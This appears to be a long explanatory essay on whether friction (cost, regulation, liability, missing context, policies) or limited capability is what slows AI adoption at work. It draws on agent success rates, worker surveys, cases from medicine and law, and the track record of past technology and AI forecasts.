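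So even where friction was low, agents needed help with more than half of these tasks. A bank that removed every obstacle to using the same agents on equally difficult work would probably do no better. In October 2026, the agents' limited ability was therefore still a major obstacle for tasks that take several hours. But the success rate for the shorter tasks had doubled in seven months at a company whose staff were already enthusiastic. As agents fail less often, friction will account for a growing share of the work that AI doesn't do.

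OpenAI's figures require some caution. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may have learned to choose better or to write clearer instructions between March and October. That would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. If they instead started handing over harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement. An agent that needs one small hint also counts as a failure, even if it saved the researcher hours.

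The results differed greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both results came from the same company, with the same tools and broadly the same rules, so differences in the work itself probably explain most of the gap. A single estimate of AI capability will therefore mislead forecasters, even about one employer.

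Anthropic's experience is similar. Patel cites the company's estimate that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. A law firm or a hospital seems very unlikely to hand over a quarter of its work in six months. That difference is partly due to friction and partly due to AI being unusually good at programming.

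### Why programmers went first

Programmers have adopted AI agents faster than most office workers have, and either lower friction or better AI performance could explain this. Programmers face less friction because they can often install a tool themselves, and they can reverse a bad change. AI is also better at programming because AI developers can train a model on problems where a computer checks the answer. Comparing programmers with accountants therefore doesn't separate the two causes.

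Patel suggested to Amodei that coding also differs from other jobs because a program's code records much of what a new programmer would have to learn, and an agent can read it. Amodei agreed that reading the code can replace months of getting to know it, and said that customers seldom complained about Claude Code's lack of experience at their company. Few other jobs have such a record. An accountant may know that one client always pays late but never defaults, even if nobody has written it down.

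Patel's podcast is a small example of office work, other than programming, that has little friction. He is keen on AI, has spent years building tools with it, and has no legal department to persuade. Much of the work is with text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He told Amodei that models did this about seven-tenths as well as he wanted, but that he couldn't teach them to improve as he could a new employee, so he still hired people. This is one employer's experience, but friction can hardly be what stopped him. In the same conversation, Amodei guessed that within one to three years AI would match a video editor with six months' experience on the show. As of November 2026, it had not yet done so.

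Even in programming, the written record leaves out some of what a model needs to know. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which describes a test of coding models, reports that they struggle to work out what users want, respect unstated limits, and foresee the long-term consequences of their changes. People then have to step in. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest published score, 45.5%, even though the models could read the code of the real projects they worked on. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, designed the test to be harder than its predecessor, on which the same model scored 54.6%. The score is therefore a better guide to what models lack than to how often they fail in ordinary use.

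Software developers can also easily misjudge whether AI is helping them. Patel recalled a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a manager who waited in 2025 despite those developers' enthusiasm would have been right, even if they had looked resistant to change.

### Missing context

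Many everyday complaints about AI fit either explanation. If a chatbot writes a useless report because it lacks information about the client, one person will blame the chatbot and another will blame the company for not giving it the client's file.

*Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 professionals who often used AI, including a doctor, an accountant and a pharmacist. It describes two ways stored information goes wrong. "Context rot" happens when information outlives its usefulness. For example, after a biologist told ChatGPT that a certain technique was the best choice for one experiment, it kept recommending the technique for others. "Context collapse" happens when information from separate situations gets mixed up. For example, a radiologist with an adult male patient got suggestions about diseases of children and of the uterus, and a research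 analyst who wanted doctors in nuclear medicine got physicists with doctorates.

Users did most of the work of preventing such mistakes, by keeping separate conversations for separate clients or using different tools for different jobs. Supplying more information doesn't always help, because models are more likely to miss a fact in the middle of a very long input.

One way to tell friction from a lack of capability is to give the system the missing information and see whether its answer improves, since the definition of capability assumes that a system has the access and information it needs. The radiologist's chatbot often gave sensible suggestions once he told it about the patient, so part of the problem was the effort of telling it. The biologist's chatbot had the relevant information but misused it, which a better model could fix. Some people also avoided entering information for privacy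 reasons, which is friction however good the model is.

The test doesn't work well for knowledge that nobody has written down. A new employee learns it by asking colleagues, watching them and making mistakes. Patel would call an AI's inability to do this a lack of capability. A manager could just as reasonably say the firm has never documented its work. Both are true, and either better models or better records would help.

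The interviews can't show how common these problems are. Moss and colleagues chose frequent users from 235 volunteers, so everyone they interviewed had found AI useful enough to keep using. People who had stopped using it might have had different complaints.

### The cost of checking

Unreliable output creates work for whoever has to check it. Suppose a person would need H minutes to do a task, and AI gets it right with probability r. Instructing the AI and checking the result takes k minutes, and after a failure the person does the task by hand. The average time is then k + (1 − r)H, so AI saves time only if

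k < rH

At a success rate of 23%, OpenAI's figure for March, delegating a three-hour task saves time on average only if instructions and checking take less than 41 minutes. At October's rate of 46%, the limit is 83 minutes. A task that was not worth delegating in the spring could therefore be worth delegating in the autumn, even if checking took just as long. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the person notices every mistake. Failed attempts are often partly useful, but an invented precedent that goes unnoticed in a legal brief can do far more damage than the loss of three hours' work.

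Checking a model's output counts as a capability problem if a more reliable model would make it unnecessary, and as friction if someone would have to do it anyway, as when a hospital requires a doctor to sign every AI-written note. The two overlap, because a hospital may relax its rule after years of accurate notes, or keep it long after the notes are more accurate than the doctor's own.

People also reduce the effort of checking by choosing tasks that need less of it. The professionals Moss and colleagues interviewed often used AI for work with no single correct answer, such as brainstorming, or asked only for a rough start. One wrote newsletters by requesting eight-sentence summaries and cutting them to two or three sentences. This may help explain why so many people use AI for only a few kinds of work, where mistakes do little harm or are easy to see.

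### The bakery and the laboratory

Cost can hold back AI that works, as it did with computer vision, an older form of the technology. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined tasks people do by sight that computer vision could in principle take over. At the costs of the time, automation would have been worthwhile for American businesses in only 23% of this work, measured by the wages they paid for it.

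"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera could do the checking, but it would save at most 0.06 × 5 × $48,000, or $14,400 a year, and the system would cost far more to build and maintain. The bakery's owner therefore has a good reason not to adopt it, however enthusiastic they are about AI. A large food company could spread the same cost over hundreds of bakers.

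Cost is a form of friction as this reference defines it, but Patel tells a story that makes the bakery's problem look like something AI cannot yet do. At a dinner, a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point because training one model for the way a laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, would cost more than it saved. A new human assistant would learn each task from a few corrections.

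The laboratory and the bakery both face a cost that exists only because the system can't learn a new task cheaply. An AI that learned as the assistant does would remove that cost, but not a law that reserves a task for licensed people. General-purpose models have already removed part of the cost. A baker can now photograph a sack of flour and ask a chatbot whether it looks spoiled, without paying anyone to build a system. Whether this saves any of the $14,400 depends on how often the chatbot is right and whether taking the photograph is quicker than looking at the flour.

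## Which obstacles can workers, new firms or AI itself get around?

Even a lasting obstacle won't slow a technology if people can avoid it. A hospital may spend two years approving an AI system while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, largely because of concerns about safety. They therefore expected AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress in AI, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious organizations, whereas "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive."

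### Workers who don't wait for permission

Hospitals have to do far less for doctors to use a chatbot than they did for earlier medical software. To install a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a hospital's medical director has to consult colleagues, pay the vendor, hire people to connect the program to the hospital's systems, and send doctors to training sessions. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to type in the treatment plan. One member of the AI Futures Project, a doctor near San Francisco, does this regularly, and so do a growing number of his colleagues.

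The group also cites two figures: 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Both are less impressive when traced to their sources. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) explains that the 76% comes from a poll of just over 100 doctors. Only doctors who already used general-purpose chatbots could take part, so the poll can't show how common chatbot use is among all doctors.

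The 79% comes from a June 2024 survey of 1,028 American legal professionals by Clio, which sells software to law firms (*Legal Trends Report Highlights*, 2024). The legal-technology news site LawNext (2024) reports that 34% had adopted AI only minimally. The American Bar Association's survey for the same year found far less use, although use had almost tripled from 11% in 2023 (LawNext, 2025).

The table compares these figures with two later surveys of doctors, Verasight's *Physicians Survey* and the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*.

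| Who answered | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 doctors who already used chatbots | Using them in clinical decisions | 2024 | 76% |
| 840 doctors | AI for clinical decision support | 2025 | 21% |
| 1,342 American doctors | Any of 17 uses of AI | Early 2026 | 72% |
| The same doctors | Help with diagnosis | Early 2026 | 17% |
| 1,028 legal professionals | Any adoption, even minimal | 2024 | 79% |
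| The same legal professionals | Wide or universal adoption | 2024 | 25% |
| 512 lawyers in private practice | Use of AI tools | 2024 | 30% |

The AMA's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% of doctors who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of American doctors use its medical AI tool every day, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which only 39% of doctors used AI to summarize medical research at all.

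But the AI Futures Project was right about the direction. The share of doctors who used AI for research summaries tripled between 2024 and 2026, and the share who used it to help with diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%.

Census data give a better idea of how often workers use AI when their employers haven't adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds mismatches in both directions between workers' use and firms' adoption. According to the AI company TinyFish's breakdown, 14.4% of firms reported both, 6.8% reported only use by workers, and 2.5% reported only adoption by the firm. So about a third of the firms where workers used AI had not adopted it themselves.

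But the 6.8% doesn't measure secret use, because one person answered both questions for the firm and so must have known what the workers were doing. The questions also covered different periods, six months for workers and two weeks for the firm, which explains some of the mismatch.

For *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany in the second half of 2024. Of these employees, 64% used AI at work at least occasionally, under a broad definition that included translation software and voice assistants. Only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool.

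Workers who had found their own tool used AI less. About 23% of them used it often or always, compared with 45% of those whose employer had provided it. Multiplying the shares gives the number of frequent users that each route produced:

- workers' own choice: 0.64 × ⅔ × 0.23 ≈ 10% of employees
- employer's choice: 0.64 × ⅓ × 0.45 ≈ 10% of employees

Twice as many workers used AI on their own as used a tool from their employer, but the number of frequent users was no higher among those using it on their own. Workers with an employer's tool also received more training and reported larger productivity gains. Some of the difference may exist because employers buy AI for the jobs that suit it best.

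Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports a similar pattern among Americans. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 38% of those on free versions used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% for people who paid for a subscription themselves and 76% for those whose employer paid. Epoch AI notes that employer-paid access may lead people to use AI more for work, but people who already rely on it at work may also ask their employer to pay for it.

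Nobody knows how much of this use breaks the rules. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes a survey for Lenovo in which between a fifth and a third of workers at large organizations used AI outside the IT department's control. MarketingProfs reports a survey of 1,003 American workers in which 59% used tools their employer had not approved. Yet 57% said their manager knew about it and supported it, and senior managers were the most likely to use unapproved tools. Often, a tool seems to be unapproved only because nobody has got round to approving it.

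Other employees knowingly break a rule. In a study of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, listed on Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, almost half of those who used AI at work admitted using it inappropriately. In the Australian results, published by KPMG (2025), 44% had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. A ban is evidently a weak obstacle when employees can open the tool in a browser.

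Some rules do hold people back. The ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* (2025) found that 31% of legal professionals personally used generative AI at work in 2024, up from 27% the year before, while the share reporting that their firm used it fell from 24% to 21%. The report attributes the slow growth to restrictive policies. But when Clio asked people why they had held back, 59% were unsure that AI would help with their work and 44% didn't trust it, doubts that lifting a ban would not have resolved.

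Workers can also get around AI that their employer wants them to use. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand. *Fortune* attributes this to fear of becoming obsolete, but the 54% would also include anyone who skipped the tool once, perhaps because typing a two-line reply was quicker.

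The boldest workers therefore determine how early AI use begins, but they have less influence on how deeply a firm comes to rely on it, because they can't reassign staff or change what a department does. In the Census data, firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in it were more likely to have cut jobs. Workers' own use of AI had no significant link with job cuts after controlling for those factors.

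### Starting a new firm

A lawyer at an established firm can choose to use a chatbot but usually can't change how the firm charges its clients, whereas someone starting a new firm can choose its pricing. Suppose a contract takes ten hours at $300 an hour and earns the firm $3,000. If AI cuts the work to four hours, a firm that bills by the hour earns only $1,200. A new firm could charge a fixed $2,000, a third less than the old price, and earn $500 for each hour worked. The new firm therefore gains from using AI as much as possible, while the established firm would have to change its pricing first.

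Clients would probably welcome fixed fees, since 71% of those in Clio's report preferred to pay one for a whole case. But law firms have been slow to switch. They used fixed fees for only 34% more of their cases in 2024 than in 2016, and hourly billing was still the norm.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, suggests that nimble start-ups, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber did, might speed up adoption across a whole industry by taking customers from more cautious competitors. It adds that existing laws, new regulation, customers' preferences, and the fear of lawsuits or a public backlash could stop them.

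Replacing incumbents takes years even when nothing stops the newcomers. Suppose newcomers have 1% of a market and the ratio of their sales to the incumbents' sales grows by 50% a year. After t years the ratio is

(1/99) × 1.5^t

The two groups have equal sales when this ratio reaches 1, which takes about 11 years. If the ratio doubles every year instead, it still takes more than six years, because the newcomers start so small. Incumbents could shorten the wait by copying the newcomers, in which case AI would spread without much displacement.

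The best-documented fast growth is among companies that sell AI. Amodei told Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, that Anthropic had no revenue at the start of 2023. It made about $100 million that year and about ten times as much in 2024, and its annualized revenue had passed $4 billion by mid-2025. This shows how quickly a new company can grow when customers don't have to give anything up to buy its product. But a business that moves its accounts to an AI-built accounting firm has to leave its current accountant, so Anthropic's sales are poor evidence of how quickly businesses will switch.

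Incumbents do not always lag behind. In the Census data, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, compared with 18% of all firms. Few very large firms are new, so most of these firms are incumbents. Amodei says large firms are slow because a company with 10,000 or 100,000 employees is organized to do things in a certain way. That fits these figures if large firms buy AI early but reorganize late.

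### Letting AI do the integration

Much of the cost of adopting new software comes from connecting it to existing systems, moving data and writing instructions for staff. If AI can do this work, adopting it costs less. The AI Futures Project adds that language models need less integration than earlier AI, because a professional can consult one much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

Two rewrites of large programs in 2026 show how much cheaper the technical part has become. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, to the programming language Rust. The engineer converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing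 more than 800,000 lines. The engineer who did most of the work, with support from a team, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

A firm that has put off replacing an old system because of the programming cost now has much less reason to wait. But Bun's developers and GitHub needed approval from unusually few people, because they controlled the programs they were replacing and their own engineers could judge whether the new version was ready. A bank that rewrites its payment system also has to satisfy its auditors, its regulator and the other banks that connect to it. If the new system loses a customer's money, the bank needs someone who can explain why. AI can draft documents for all of these people, but it can't approve those documents for them.

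After a drug trial, a company writes a clinical study report, which normally takes about nine weeks. Amodei said that in Anthropic's work with the drug company Novo Nordisk, Claude drafted one in five minutes and a person then needed a few days to check it. Human review therefore accounted for nearly all of the time the report still took.

A firm that connects an agent to its systems must also decide what the agent may do there. TinyFish compares agents with spreadsheets, which spread through offices in the 1980s. Firms had to control them properly only about twenty years later, after a series of expensive mistakes. A mistake in a spreadsheet stays in that spreadsheet until someone copies the result, but an agent can change records in another company's system before anyone notices. An IT department may reasonably take longer to grant an agent access than the agent takes to write the connection.

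### AI companies as their own first customers

The AI Futures Project's main forecast doesn't depend on most workplaces adopting AI quickly. The group expects AI companies to use their own models to speed up AI research, which would produce better models that speed up the research further. These companies already face little friction in adopting AI, and they face little regulation. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay their research.

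This route would help less if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. As Second Thoughts explains, they think AI improves through real-world use, so developers have to wait for each version to spread before they can learn how to build the next. Self-driving cars needed two decades of this, because every improvement required more time on the road. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars were slow to improve because their software learned inefficiently. AI that learned as efficiently as a person would not need decades of practice.

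Amodei's account partly supports both. He said that some models seem good at coding but "aren't good in the way that's actually relevant," and that selling directly to users helps Anthropic learn what to improve. But programmers try new tools within hours, so Anthropic can collect this feedback from a small, enthusiastic group without waiting for insurance companies.

For ordinary workplaces, faster research mostly means better models arrive sooner. That would help offices held back by unreliable output, but not those whose clients forbid them to upload files. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent AI could eventually help cut red tape too, but no system has yet shown that ability.

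The group also expects governments and armed forces to be important early adopters, and cites contracts worth up to $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. Amodei's experience suggests that selling to these customers involves a lot of friction. He said that earning Anthropic's share, up to $200 million, from a coding start-up would have taken about a tenth of the effort. A signed contract is also weak evidence of how many officers use the software.

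### Radiology after 2016

Medicine has many obstacles that people can't get around by being bolder, but they are easily blamed for delays that have other causes. For example, the sepsis program that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, made by the medical-records company Epic, missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that refused such tools were avoiding products that didn't work.

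Radiology is the most famous case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci points out that radiologists still filled the halls of their annual conference in December 2025 (Klenske, 2025, *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*).

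The crowd shows that AI had not replaced radiologists, but not how much they used it. Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists who spend 60% of their time reading scans and the rest advising other doctors and performing procedures. If AI halves the reading time, seven radiologists can do the same work. If the workload then grows by 4% a year, the hospital needs all ten again after nine years. A forecaster who looked only at staffing would wrongly conclude that the hospital had not adopted AI.

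Hinton's forecast also combined a claim about capability with a claim about jobs. Even software that reads every scan correctly doesn't replace a radiologist if someone still has to perform the procedures, take responsibility for the report, and explain it to a surgeon. In Verasight's 2025 survey, 10% of doctors used AI to interpret images. The survey covered all specialties, most of which rarely read scans, so the share among radiologists was probably much higher.

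### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

A state can remove a legal obstacle that no worker or start-up could get around. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews the decisions for the next 400 patients afterwards, and from then on checks only a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

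Under these rules, supervising each patient takes less work as evidence accumulates. At 50 patients a week, the company would reach the last stage in ten weeks. It could then treat many more patients with little extra work for the physician, provided the sample stayed small. If the rules had required a physician's signature every time, the work per patient would have stayed the same however well the system performed.

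Acne is also a cautious place to start. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so its mistakes should seldom be dangerous. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but only after a doctor had first prescribed them. Neither program shows how soon a state would let AI prescribe a new heart drug. Utah could also withdraw or narrow its permission, as it did when it tightened its rules on who may own a law firm.

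### Law, liability and preference

Utah's permission doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system saves a doctor $30 worth of time per patient but leads to one $500,000 claim for every 10,000 patients, an average cost of $50 a patient. The doctor saves money by using the system if malpractice insurance covers those claims, but loses $20 a patient if it doesn't. The doctor can lose money this way even if they would have made just as many mistakes without the system, because the insurance already covers the doctor's own mistakes.

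When the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt AI, clear rules on liability came first. Doctors also counted coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance among their most important requirements for an AI tool. Many doctors don't know their own employer's position on AI. In a survey by the doctors' network Doximity, 47% said their institution's process for making decisions about AI was "still evolving," and only 8% said it was clear.

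Uncertainty about liability has not kept doctors from using AI for paperwork and research, where they can check the output before relying on it. In the small poll of chatbot users, 97% did at least some checking. The doctor makes the final decision and remains responsible for it, much as if the advice had come from a textbook. Liability is a harder obstacle when the AI makes the decision itself. A worker can't get around it by using the tool secretly, because the secrecy would make a lawsuit worse.

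Customers' preferences are a weaker obstacle than a legal ban because customers disagree, and a ban stops even the willing ones. In Clio's report, 42% of legal clients preferred a firm that used or was exploring AI, 31% preferred one that didn't, and the rest had no preference. A firm that uses AI can serve the first group without persuading the second. Some of the 31% might change their minds if the AI firm charged half as much.

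Many patients already use AI for medical advice. In the AMA survey, 30% of doctors believed that most of their patients used AI, though only 8% said that most of them admitted it. The AI Futures Project quotes Reddit users who advise one another to skip the doctor. Patients can do that for advice, but they still need a prescription if a chatbot recommends an antibiotic. This friction sometimes prevents harm. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat an imaginary patient's urinary tract infection but didn't mention that she was pregnant. Copilot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus.

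## How should a forecaster weigh a friction argument?

A forecaster who knows that doctors worry about liability still has to decide how much to lower an estimate of how many doctors will use AI in 2030. Earlier forecasts of new technology give some idea of how large such corrections should be, but the best-known forecasts are a biased sample.

### The doubts people remember

Preece's errand boys, the Western Union memo and Clifford Stoll's essay often appear in lists of famous wrong predictions. People who compile these lists start with products that everyone now uses and look for someone who doubted them. Suppose a critic doubts 100 new products and 20 succeed. The critic was right 80 times, but a compiler who starts from the 20 successes will find 20 mistakes and no correct doubts. The lists also omit the enthusiasts who praised the other 80, because hardly anyone remembers those products.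 In 1972, for example, forecasters expected Goodyear's moving sidewalks to be a $6 billion business by the 1980s, but few people now quote those who disagreed.

Professional forecasters seldom publish evidence of how accurate their forecasts were. According to *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), many of their forecasts belong to the clients who paid for them and stay secret. Conditions also change so much over time that forecasters have little incentive to check their old forecasts.

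In *Megamistakes* (1989), the marketing professor Steven Schnaars checked dozens of studies, including corporate forecasts from the 1960s and predictions in *Business Week* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Only about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. Video recorders and microwave ovens spread as predicted, but quadraphonic stereo and interactive television didn't. Most of the growth forecasts were "grossly optimistic," Schnaars writes in a passage reprinted in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*.

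In 1968, when businesses used only 4,000 fax machines for correspondence, one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. The machines were slow and expensive, and sales took nearly twenty years to approach 300,000 a year, so someone who doubted the forecast in 1968 would have been right for all that time.

Schnaars mostly examined forecasts of growth, often from people with a reason to be enthusiastic, so the 20% is not the chance that a new technology will succeed, and he couldn't compare optimists with doubters. His verdicts also depend on when he gave them. In 1989 he counted the Picturephone and videotex, an early way to bank and look up information from home, as failures, but laptops and the web later provided what both were meant to offer.

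In Wise's sample of American predictions from 1890 to 1940, people who doubted change did no better than those who expected it. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of collecting memorable blunders, and still found a poor record overall. These reviews are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but they don't justify assuming that every new technology will spread slowly.

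Schnaars made an exception for computing, where even bold forecasts had come true. In 1962 John Mauchly, who helped design some of the first computers, predicted that businessmen would carry computers in their pockets by the 1980s. Schnaars thought such forecasts succeeded because computers kept getting better and cheaper for decades, without reversals. AI has done the same so far, so forecasts of rapid growth may suit it better than they suited moving sidewalks. But the exception applied to computing as a whole. In 1984 most analysts expected fast growth for the computerphone, a telephone with a PC built in, but it failed. A forecaster can likewise be right about AI in general and wrong about a particular AI product.

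### How forecasts of AI have done

Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a hard coding test by the end of 2030, but a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

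Enthusiasts did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scored the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five tests of AI were fairly accurate overall, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which put the companies' annualized revenue at $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. A forecaster who started from the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19 billion.

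| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 | 40% (median of the 421) | 40.7% |
| Capability: the same test at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability: score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, at the end of 2025 | 62% (median of the 421) | 82% |
| Revenue: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized, at the end of 2025 | $16 billion (median of the 421) | $30.4 billion |
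| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic, annualized, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Use: share of American work hours assisted by AI in 2025 | 4% (median expert) | 5.7% |
| Public concern: Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, 2025 | 2% (median of the 421) | 0.6% |

Scored forecasts of workplace use are rare. The 4% in the table comes from the panel of 339 experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). AI already assisted 4.1% of work hours in November 2024, so the median expert in effect predicted no growth. The miss was small in percentage points, but a forecaster who repeats this mistake every year will soon be far too low.

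The panel's median forecast is that AI will assist 18% of work hours in 2030. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the share grew at a logistic rate of about 0.46 a year between November 2024 and August 2025, and would reach about 36% by the middle of 2030 if that rate continued. A forecast of 18% implies a rate of only about 0.27, or a low ceiling. The experts must expect either friction or weak capability to slow AI down, but we can't tell which from the forecast alone. The observed rate may also be too high, since it comes from only two survey readings. On Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small play-money market on the same question, traders gave a 31% chance to a share below 15% and a 23% chance to one between 30% and 50%.

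Forecasts of AI's wider effects on society, like forecasts of public concern, have more often been too dramatic. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated much of the technology, including the popularity of chatbots. It also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly that scale. Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now,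 and Todd confirms they were right.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) could give the opposite impression, since only one of the five settled forecasts it lists came true. The misses include Hinton's on radiologists and a prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site grades "the loudest public predictions," and predictions of modest progress seldom make headlines. This selection makes optimists look bad, just as selecting famous doubts makes doubters look bad.

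### Did firms do what they planned?

The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it within six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to. Allen found that the adoption rate at the end of June was in line with that figure.

The plans for AI use that firms made around the turn of 2026 were slightly too high. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI at the time and that firms' expectations implied 22% within six months. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists every Census reading. The readings averaged 21% from mid-May to late July, when the six months were ending, and first passed 22% in early August. A forecaster who trusted the firms' plans would have been off by about one point, and one who assumed no change by about three.

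Firms' later plans for AI use proved too low. In surveys from December to May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it.

Firms' plans can add up to the correct adoption total even if individual firms predict their own behavior badly. If 3% of firms planned to adopt AI and didn't, and another 3% adopted it without planning to, the errors cancel. Plans are still useful for short forecasts because managers know which purchases have a budget and which are stuck in legal review. For the same reason, a forecaster who starts from firms' plans shouldn't lower the estimate again for obstacles that managers already know about.

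Nobody yet knows whether longer plans are as reliable. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. These forecasts can't be checked until about 2029.

### From an obstacle to a number

A forecaster should first choose a measure of adoption. "AI use among accountants" could mean the number of firms that have bought a tool, the number of accountants who opened it this month, or the hours they spent on it. A rule that a partner must sign every AI-prepared tax return would barely affect the number of firms that buy a tool, but it could hold down the hours accountants spend using it.

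The next step is to find a technology that spread under similar conditions. McKinsey's *Beating the odds*, an article on entering new markets, recommends a "reference class" of similar cases as a check on an executive's optimism. The class should include failures, which are easy to overlook because few people remember them. Email at work is a reasonable comparison for chatbots that employees open in a browser. An agent that needs access to patient records is more like earlier hospital software, and reorganizing a whole firm around AI is more like electrifying a factory. If several comparisons seem equally good, averaging them makes sense. Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, reviewed 25 years of studies and found that they supported combining forecasts.

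A forecaster can also estimate the speed from recent data. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If every firm eventually adopts, the speed is about 0.5 a year, close to that of hybrid corn in Kansas, and half of all firms would use AI by early 2029. If only 50% of firms ever adopt, the speed is about 0.7, and 41% of firms would use AI by early 2029. Both curves fit the two readings equally well, so a forecaster can't learn the ceiling from them.

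The forecaster then has to decide whether the obstacle delays the start of adoption, slows it or limits how far it goes. Delays are hardest to estimate when nobody knows how to remove the obstacle. The car phones of the late 1940s filled the trunk, and a city had enough radio capacity for only dozens of calls at once. Evans argues that nobody could have started work on a solution in 1948, because it required computers and cellular networks that took another thirty years to develop. It is sensible to ask whether engineers know what to do next, but the answer can be wrong. In 2017 Evans thought that a voice interface for general use would need general AI, which he thought was at least a few decades away. People could hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT about six years later.

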